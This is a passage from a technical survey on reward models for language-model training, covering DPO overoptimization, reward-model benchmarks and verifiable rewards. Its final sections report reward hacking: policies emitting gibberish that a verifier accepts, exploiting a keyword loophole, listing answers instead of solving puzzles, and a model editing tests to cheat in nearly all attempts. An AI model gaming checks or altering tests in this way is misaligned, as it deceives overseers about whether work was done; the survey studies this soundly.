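The implicit reward did worse than a separate reward model when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, it did about as well or, after training on chat, ten points better. Razin and colleagues don't explain this result. They also found a large gap on held-out chat data, where Lin's team had found none, so the size of the gap probably depends on the models, data and training settings.

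### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but its policies still deteriorate with too much training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments on Reddit summaries with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights and seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much like the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. With a weak penalty, the policies performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest policies deteriorated almost immediately.

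Two related methods, SLiC and IPO, showed the same pattern. SLiC stops increasing the gap between implicit rewards once it reaches 1, while IPO moves the gap toward 1 from either side. IPO kept the policy closer to its starting model, and the largest policy trained with it showed little or no decline. For a given model size, a policy's accuracy as an implicit reward model hardly predicted the quality of its summaries.

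One cause is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −2 and −7 give the same 62% prediction as +2 and −3, although with −2 and −7 both responses have become less probable. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the data contain no information about their quality. In the simplest case, one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the starting model treats A and B equally, a policy that splits its answers evenly between them has the same loss as one that almost always answers C. In a small artificial task, the researchers saw DPO, IPO and SLiC move probability to sequences outside the data.

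The probability of chosen responses can fall during DPO without making the model worse. Developers usually start DPO from a model they have trained to imitate those responses, so almost any change to the model makes them less probable on average. In the experiments, summaries improved at first as the probability fell and got worse only later.

A separate reward model is just as unconstrained on responses that nobody has compared. But in reinforcement learning, the policy generates such responses during training and the KL penalty applies to them directly, whereas DPO computes its loss only on stored responses.

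### Can a separate reward model add anything?

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Responses that the policy writes later add none, because the reward model labels them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training with a separate reward model leads to the same policy as training directly on the comparisons, if reward models and policies can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

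After the original DPO paper, most studies comparing the two approaches favored two stages, with a reward model fitted before the policy is trained. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues removed as many other differences as they could, using DPO to train every policy to summarize Reddit posts. One policy learned directly from the human comparisons. For the other, they fitted a scalar reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as the chosen and rejected responses. The second policy did better according to GPT-4o, by about 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data. Training with the reward model could also improve a policy that had already finished DPO on the same comparisons.

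The experiments counted against several explanations. Both policies were trained with the same number of updates and the same penalty. Adding prompts until the second policy had nearly three times as much training data barely helped, so the benefit didn't come from the amount of data. Scalar reward models were more accurate than implicit ones even on data similar to their training data, but that difference itself needs explaining.

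Swamy and colleagues propose that judging is often easier to learn than generating. To judge a path through a maze, for example, a model only has to learn that good paths reach the exit without crossing a wall, which it can learn from a varied set of examples. To generate a path, a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to find simple functions first, so fitting a reward model yields a fairly simple judge. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best according to some simple judge, while DPO searches all policies. DPO's implicit reward is also hard to learn, because it has to express the value of every next token.

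One observation supports the claim that judging summaries is simple. In best-of-n sampling, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. The proposal also predicts that the advantage of two stages should vanish when judging is as hard as generating, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, generating is hardly harder than judging. Adding a reward model improved the DPO policy's win rate by about one point at most.
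- **ROUGE as the rater.** To judge a summary by its word overlap with a reference, a model has to know the reference, and then it could simply write it out. Adding a reward model brought no improvement. Another pass of ordinary DPO did bring a small one, so the policy had not reached its limit.

Both results fit the prediction, but the ROUGE result also fits Razin's account. ROUGE gives higher scores for particular words, so a method that relies on particular words loses little on that test.

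Razin and colleagues also dispute part of the argument, the claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because they have to learn to generate. If that were true, implicit rewards should fail where generating is very hard. The team tested this on a problem that Leike's team had cited as easy to check but hard to solve, finding a round trip through every point of a network. After training on correct and incorrect trips, the implicit reward recognized correct ones in new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a scalar model, even though the model behind the implicit reward never produced a correct trip when asked to generate one.

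The policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without making correct answers more than e^(δ/β) times as probable as before. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is 148. If the starting model produces a correct trip once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still need about seven billion attempts to produce one.

So the difficulty of generation can't by itself explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may explain why policies trained with DPO are often worse, which is the larger part of Swamy's claim.

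A theoretical analysis by Shi, Song and colleagues, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), suggests that neither approach is always better. They show that the better choice depends on whether the reward model or the policy is more limited in what it can represent. If both are equally limited, DPO on fresh responses can outperform both ordinary DPO and the two-stage method. They also construct a case where the true reward depends on only a few features (a sparse reward), and learning a separate reward model takes far fewer comparisons than DPO.

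### Direct methods in recent recipes

Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. But DPO has remained in use alongside reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting what data a model was trained on, describes the typical modern recipe as imitation of good responses, DPO and reinforcement learning, and says DPO usually comes after imitation.

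Other recipes leave out DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning with an openly available reward model of 8 billion weights, for open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. This stage uses 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but not the accompanying human choices, which DPO would have needed. Mellum 2's training went from imitation to reinforcement learning with programmed checks. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every training prompt in the reinforcement learning stage had an answer that a program could verify, so the stage needed neither comparisons nor a trained reward model.

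## 2024 to 2026: how reward models are tested, and the effect of better data

The most direct way to test a separately trained reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the policy's responses, but this takes a full training run for each reward model. A bad result is also ambiguous, because the training algorithm may have failed to maximize a good reward. Developers therefore rely mostly on tests that need less compute and hope these predict how training will turn out.

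### What each kind of test can show

Held-out accuracy is easy to measure, but disagreement between raters limits how high it can go. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy ceiling of 60% to 70% on the test sets then in common use, including Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and OpenAI's summary comparisons. Newer training sets had no test set.

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each with one response that is better for a reason someone has checked, such as a bug in the other response's code. A perfect reward model would score close to 100%. But a benchmark covers only the responses its makers chose, which may differ from those a policy will write.

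Best-of-n sampling tests a reward model on a policy's own responses. The reward model picks one of n responses to each prompt, and the test counts how often that response is correct. This needs no further training, but it can miss errors that a policy would learn to exploit during reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further from the starting model.

If the true reward function is known, as in a game, researchers can measure how far the learned one is from it. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because two reward functions can differ a great deal and still lead to the same best policy. Adam Gleave and colleagues solved this problem in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) with a measure called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

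C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and γ the discount factor. The average is over situations S and S′ and actions A drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Potential shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, changes R but not C, because all the h terms cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over many random steps:

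distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores added constants and changes of scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions. It is 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much worse the best policy for the learned reward can be than the best policy for the true reward. The measure needs no policy training, but it does need the true reward function, which nobody has for a chat assistant.

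### RewardBench

Lambert's team released the first benchmark for reward models in March 2024. Its core has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Scoring works like held-out accuracy, so random guessing scores 50%.

The items come from existing datasets and cover four areas:

- **Chat** pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weaker model, or a highly rated response with a poorly rated one.
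- **Chat Hard** includes rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
- **Safety** contains dangerous requests, where refusing is correct, and harmless requests with alarming words, where refusing is wrong.
- **Reasoning** pairs working code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions to math problems with incorrect ones.

The best open model in the paper, ArmoRM with 8 billion weights, scored 96.9% on Chat but 76.8% on Chat Hard. The test also showed a weakness of implicit rewards on the older held-out sets. Tülu 2, a 70-billion-weight model trained with DPO, scored 97.5% on Chat but 52.8% on those sets, while most of the leading scalar models scored above 70% on them.

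The best RewardBench scores soon passed 90%, and the test stopped separating good models from better ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the other tests variously rose, fell or stayed the same. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

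### Separating substance from style

RM-Bench, published in October 2024, tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers or merely polished ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,327 prompts, with 529 in math, 228 in code, 129 in chat and 441 in safety. Unit tests show which code responses are correct, and answer keys show which math responses are. For chat, the makers inserted factual errors into a good response from GPT-4o to produce the rejected one.

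Each correct and each incorrect response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. Random guessing scores 50% at each difficulty level.

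Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 for a correct answer and 1.5 for an elaborate style. The correct response then leads by 2.5 in an easy comparison, where only it is elaborate, and by 1.0 in a normal one, where the styles match. It trails by 0.5 in a hard one, where only the wrong response is elaborate. Real models showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues report that a leading 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 scored 88.9% on easy comparisons, 71.9% on normal ones and 42.1% on hard ones, so in most hard comparisons it gave the wrong answer a higher reward.

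### Human votes and four-way choices

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a test with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. One part contains pairs of responses that users voted on in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The other part has 32 responses to each prompt, and an answer key or a program determines which are correct. The votes are closer to what users want, but they also reflect users' disagreements and taste for style. The correctness part avoids this problem because its items have clear answers, but it covers only tasks that a program can grade.

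*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the format harder by giving the reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones. The correct one must score highest, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. A reward model that gets 90% of pairs right would get 0.9³ ≈ 73% of these items right if its errors on the three incorrect responses were independent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

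About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Many earlier tests took their prompts from benchmarks that researchers also use to evaluate policies, so a correlation between the two could come from shared questions. The six domains differ in how the makers decided which response was right. The last column gives scores for the strongest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, a scalar reward model with 8 billion weights:

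| Domain | Items | Basis for the correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on accuracy | 87.9 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the instruction | 67.8 |
| Math | 183 | Majority answer, then a check by hand | 83.1 |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria, then a check by hand | 97.3 |
| Focus | 495 | The other responses answer an altered prompt | 99.2 |
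| Ties | 102 | Hand-written questions with several right answers | 83.9 |

Ties has its own scoring rule. When asked to name a color of the rainbow, a model can correctly answer "red" or "green", and neither answer should get a meaningfully higher reward. The score depends partly on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.0 and "brown" 1.5, the order is correct, but the 0.5 gap between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the 1.0 gap between "red" and "green". A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "green".

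### The best scores and the items that remain hard

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) compared several types of reward model. Its own system, a language model that consults rubrics and tools before judging, scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2 and 91.5 on RM-Bench. With extra material for each item, such as reference answers, its RewardBench 2 score rose to 86.0. The strongest Skywork model scored 86.5 and 96.0 on the two benchmarks in 2025 without that material, but the paper's comparison included only a weaker Skywork model.

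On JudgeBench, a test built from difficult questions with known answers, the strongest Skywork model scored 83.4. OpenRS, a system that uses evaluation material prepared for each item, scored 93.1 in Chen's comparison. Reasoning models also do well on this test, but their scores vary by subject. Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting got every coding item right but only 67.5% of the knowledge items, while the Skywork model got 85.7% of the coding items and 79.9% of the knowledge items.

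Precise instructions remain the hardest domain of RewardBench 2 for the Skywork model. A program can easily check an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", but a scalar reward model has to detect the violation in a single reading and express it in one number. IF-RewardBench, a 2026 test in which the reward model ranks several responses by how well they follow instructions, shows the same weakness. It reports Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 0.133 and Chen's system scored 0.524. If there were no ties, they ordered about 57% and 76% of pairs correctly, respectively. Chen's system did worst when the instructions came from a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot.

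Scores from different papers aren't always comparable, even on the same test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out the Ties items and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 to develop its judge's instructions. Of the items left for testing, only 60 are on precise instructions.

### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Xueru Wen and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies, using artificial preferences so that the true quality of each policy was known. They found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top reward models.

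Malik and colleagues tested reward models separately in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses to each prompt, all from the same 8-billion-parameter policy, on seven benchmarks in math, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. Scores on the factuality items predicted the results best, probably because spotting false statements helps with many tasks.

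They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. Training it with DPO on the same preference data instead raised the average to 60.3. Very weak reward models led to worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies at about the level of DPO.

The exceptions were reward models that came from a different line of base models than the policy, or were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. With these reward models, the policy did much worse, even when the reward model had one of the highest scores on RewardBench 2. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove this effect. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

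### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Noam Razin, Zixuan Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, but a policy learns from the gaps between them. Take a policy that gives three responses 33% of the time each and a fourth 1% of the time, and two reward models that rank the four responses identically:

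| Response | Probability | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 33% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| C | 33% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| D | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the true order is A, B, C, D, both reward models have an accuracy of 100%, and both pick the same response in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning they behave differently. In the simplest case, the policy stores one adjustable number for each response, and the response's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. Each update changes the number for a response y by

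step size × π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

The average reward is 1.98 under reward model 1 and 2.87 under reward model 2. With a step size of 1, one update raises the number for A by 0.34 under reward model 1 and by 0.04 under reward model 2. The probability of A therefore rises from 33% to 44% under reward model 1, but only to 34% under reward model 2. Reward model 2's scores cover the same range, but almost all of that range separates D from the rest, and the policy hardly ever produces D.

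Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. To achieve a given improvement, training needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore do worse in a limited amount of training than a less accurate one with more widely spread scores. But a wide spread is not enough by itself, because a reward model that scores worse responses far above better ones quickly trains the policy to produce the worse ones.

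The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A weaker policy that mostly answers C or D would learn faster from reward model 2, which separates these responses by 2.8 points instead of 1.0. So no benchmark can give a reward model a single score that holds for every policy. This dependence on the policy may also contribute to Malik's result on mismatched base models.

Multiplying reward model 2's scores by ten would make the gaps between A, B and C as large as reward model 1's, but it would also weaken any KL penalty relative to the reward. So a developer who compares reward models at the same β is partly comparing their scales.

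### Ratings from people and from GPT-4

Researchers have put much of their effort into better training data. Two public datasets from 2023 used different kinds of raters. For UltraFeedback, Ganqu Cui and colleagues collected four responses from a range of language models to each of about 64,000 prompts. They had GPT-4 rate the responses, which made a large dataset affordable. For HelpSteer, NVIDIA had people rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Developers can turn either kind of rating into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the chosen one.

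Its successor, HelpSteer2, contained only about 10,000 pairs of responses, but a large NVIDIA reward model trained on it led RewardBench in June 2024 with 92.0%. This suggested that careful labels could make up for a small dataset, although the model's size also helped.

Different data also improve different skills. In Malik's experiments, a preference dataset from Skywork helped most with safety and with staying on topic, while the Tulu dataset helped most with factuality. For every base model, combining the two gave a better average than either alone. In math, the base model mattered more than the data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 beat Llama-based ones ten times as large. Eight of the 18 best reward models were trained on the data twice, so the usual limit of one pass isn't always right.

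### Forty million pairs

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Many of these had been labeled by language models and were of unknown quality. They wanted to correct the labels with as little human work as possible.

They began with about a million pairs, in eight rounds. People labeled a small "gold" set under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed, and could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. Each round then had three steps:

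1. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, a program looked for similar unchecked pairs, and it looked for more of them where the reward model had done badly. If the model had picked the wrong response, the program retrieved eight pairs. If it had given the right response a probability p above 50%, the program retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up. A probability of 60% led to four new pairs and one of 90% to a single pair.
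3. Several language models labeled the new pairs by vote, after seeing similar pairs that people had already labeled.

People did not review the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If the best reward model from the earlier rounds agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the pair without relabeling it. Otherwise, language models judged it again in the same way as before. For a second filter, the team trained a separate reward model only on pairs that people had verified. The team then kept pairs whose original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best earlier reward model. About 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained after the whole procedure.

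The team then trained ordinary scalar reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. The 8-billion-weight version averaged 85.8 across seven benchmark scores, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion weights. Even the 1.7-billion-weight version averaged 75.2. An experimental version that also learned from discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, reached 88.6.

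### Quality and quantity separately

The team used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, to test whether its size or the corrected labels caused this improvement. A model trained with 12 million additional uncorrected pairs did no better than the one trained on the small starting set. With corrected labels, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. A model trained on only 1.8% of the corrected data, about 290,000 pairs, beat the earlier 70-billion-weight model. Swapping the responses in discarded pairs also helped at every stage, which means many of those pairs had the wrong label.

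Stiennon's team, by contrast, had gotten better results by keeping doubtful labels. Its labels came from many people, while labels in public datasets often come from a few language models, which may share the same mistakes.

In other experiments, on a single round of the procedure, filtering the new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labeled pairs improved their filtering by 0.9 points, so a small number of human judgments made the automatic labels better.

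How people worked mattered as well:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full rules | 74.2 |

The same people labeled a different subset of the data in each condition. Before correction, reward models trained on these subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain in the second row may be due to chance, but the gain in the last row is much too large for that. The results cast doubt on the common practice of asking raters to choose quickly between two responses. For factual or technical questions, raters need time and tools to find out which answer is right.

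### Testing separate dimensions of preference

A correct choice between two responses doesn't show why the reward model made it. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a short, correct answer about mitochondria scores 1.23 and a long, wrong one scores −0.92. The long answer may have scored lower because it is wrong, or just because it is long.

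Their benchmark, MRMBench, instead tests the model's internal representation of a response. The researchers freeze the reward model and train a small classifier to predict a human label, such as harmful or harmless, from the model's hidden state. They test harmlessness and the five qualities rated in HelpSteer, with two labels per quality in an easy version and three in a hard one. The best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, and no model ranked near the top on every quality.

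To check whether these scores predict training results, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons and used each one to train a policy with PPO. For every quality, the correlation between the reward model's score and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But the ten models differed only in their base model and amount of training data. More data probably improves both the hidden states and the policy, so the result doesn't show that MRMBench could rank reward models built by different methods.

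The classifier shows that a hidden state contains information about correctness, but not that the reward model uses that information to compute the score. Also, on the easy complexity test, five quite different models all scored exactly 90.9%, which could happen if their classifiers always predicted the more common label.

The same hidden states can indicate when to distrust a reward. Huo and colleagues grouped labeled responses by their hidden states and, during PPO, skipped any new response that was far from every group. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random.

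### Judging what an agent did

Many newer tests cover a single field or type of task. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal answers, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. *CUARewardBench* (2025) covers agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The reward model must judge whether the agent completed its task and whether each step was correct, much as ProcessBench requires for math solutions.

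Plan-RewardBench tests how well a model judges an agent's complete course of action, including its tool calls and their results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Aligning Agents via Planning*, 2026) built it from 1,171 pairs in which two agents attempt the same task with the same tools. About 70% of the attempts are natural runs. In others, the team introduced specific faults, such as ignoring a changed budget or repeating a failed call, while keeping length and format similar so that neither would reveal which attempt was better. A panel of language models chose the better attempt in each pair, and two people who checked a sample agreed well with each other.

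The language model Qwen-Plus had the highest average score, 69.96%, compared with 50% for guessing. A scalar reward model with 70 billion weights scored 69.21%. No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 identified the better refusal of a dangerous request 84.8% of the time but scored 45.8% on the hardest planning tasks, which involved several turns of conversation. Scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on refusals. The refusal category has only 51 pairs, so its percentages are rough.

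Skywork's better data helped little here. Its two 8-billion-parameter models in the comparison averaged about 66%, below the older 70-billion-parameter model they had beaten by a wide margin on RM-Bench. Nearly all of Skywork's training examples were probably ordinary chat responses.

Accuracy fell sharply when the attempts were long. Most judges were fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, but several did worse than guessing above 32,000. Accuracy fell most for language models that read both attempts together, probably because they had twice as much text to process. It fell more gradually for scalar models, which score each attempt separately.

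The mistakes also followed patterns that a policy could exploit. When a user changed a request halfway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. They rewarded agents for retrying a failed call even when nothing had changed to make it succeed. When no tool was needed, they often preferred an agent that used one to an agent that answered directly. A policy trained on these judgments could raise its reward by making pointless tool calls.

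## From 2025: programs that check answers used directly as the reward

For some tasks, developers don't need a reward model, because a program can test the result. It can compare a final number with an answer key, run code against unit tests, or count the words in a response. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, explains that developers prefer such checks because a program returns the same score every time, uses almost no compute, and doesn't reward a policy for flattery, as a learned scorer can. These advantages help only if passing the check means achieving the goal.

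Uesato's team had already trained a policy with an answer check as the reward in 2022. The method spread widely only after late 2024, when it got a name and DeepSeek applied it on a large scale.

### Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tülu 3 is a family of open language models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The objective is the usual one with a KL penalty, but a program gives the reward, which is 10 if it finds the response correct and 0 if it doesn't. The team used about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH, and a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check.

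This stage came last, after imitation and DPO. In the 8-billion-weight model, it raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, and from 81.1% to 82.4% on following precise instructions. The average over 12 benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, so the gains were mostly on the tasks that the program checked.

The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the program's reward, but this gave noisier results and lower accuracy on GSM8K. A reward model was still useful for initializing the network that PPO uses to predict future reward. Overoptimization still occurred. When the team weakened the KL penalty and the policy moved further from its starting model, its average benchmark score usually fell.

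### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained largely with programmed rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model without any imitation stage. Its reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts:

- **Accuracy:** a program compared the final answer to a math problem with the key, or compiled the code and ran it on test cases.
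- **Format:** the policy earned reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags.

Neither part of the reward scored the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human competitor. Responses grew much longer as the policy increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

DeepSeek said it didn't use neural reward models, either outcome or process, on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates training. It had tried process reward models during development but gave them up, partly because general reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps.

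R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek also trained the model to imitate readable examples and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result.

DeepSeek still used learned reward models for requests that no program could check. One was a scalar reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. The team also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. A second reward model, for safety, was trained on responses labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the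 reasoning too.

These two models supplied rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat responses, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The stage also used programmed rewards, so the chat gains can't be credited to the reward models alone.

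### From zeros and ones to a training signal

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, which is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward r_i with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

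A positive A_i makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Take the problem about the farmer's eggs, where the right answer is $64. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 of 16 answers reach $64, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The signal depends on how many of the 16 are right:

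| Right answers | Signal for each right answer | Signal for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

If the answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average, and the question contributes nothing to the update. This is the extreme case of Razin's result that a policy learns slowly when its responses get similar scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a version of the algorithm that discards such groups of answers.

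The same formula applies when the checker makes a mistake. If it passes one wrong answer and fails the other 15, that wrong answer gets a signal of 3.87, and training pushes the policy strongly toward it.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Many rule-based checkers make the opposite mistake of rejecting right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used math checkers on responses from an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, because hand-written rules don't cover every equivalent form. For example, a checker may accept "3 hours" and reject "180 minutes".

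The rejections were more common on harder datasets and with stronger policies, whose answers tend to be more complex. Small differences in the checking software also affect how many correct answers are accepted. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct, reworded answers.

One remedy is a learned verifier, here a language model that compares a response with the answer key. Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and sent only rejected answers to a verifier with 1.5 billion weights. A policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

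They then fine-tuned the verifier to recognize more correct answers. It became more accurate on their test set, but after about 450 training iterations the policy's reward rose sharply while its answers got worse, as judged by GPT-4o, the reference judge. The policy had learned to output a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The policy's best version averaged 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone.

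Even before fine-tuning, the verifier had accepted meaningless symbols in 23.6% of the team's tests, but the policy didn't exploit this during training, perhaps because it was too weak to find the trick. Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. Written reasoning gives a policy more text to influence before the verdict. One verifier without it, with 3 billion weights, accepted each of the team's main types of trick answer at most 1.1% of the time, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

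### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

How much harm a checker's errors do depends less on how common they are than on whether the policy can produce them at will. Suppose the errors are random. If the checker accepts a share f₁ of wrong answers and rejects a share f₂ of right ones, the average rewards of right and wrong answers differ by

J = 1 − f₁ − f₂

With f₁ = 1% and f₂ = 14%, the difference J is 0.85 instead of 1, so right answers still earn more and learning is only somewhat slower. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2. A Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. With half of the rewards reversed, J is zero and the model didn't learn. The formula doesn't explain why a Llama model collapsed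 when only 30% were reversed.

Errors tied to a feature of the response are more dangerous. In another experiment, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The trained policy solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no such error.

Unit tests can contain loopholes of this kind because they cover only some of what a program should do. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated search found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests. In a set of logic puzzles, the checker tested only how a solution classified the examples, so trained models learned to list each example's classification instead of finding the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The result can be worse when a policy can edit the tests. One small model, Phi-4-mini, cheated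 in 99.9% of attempts by the end of training and solved 1.2% of the tasks.

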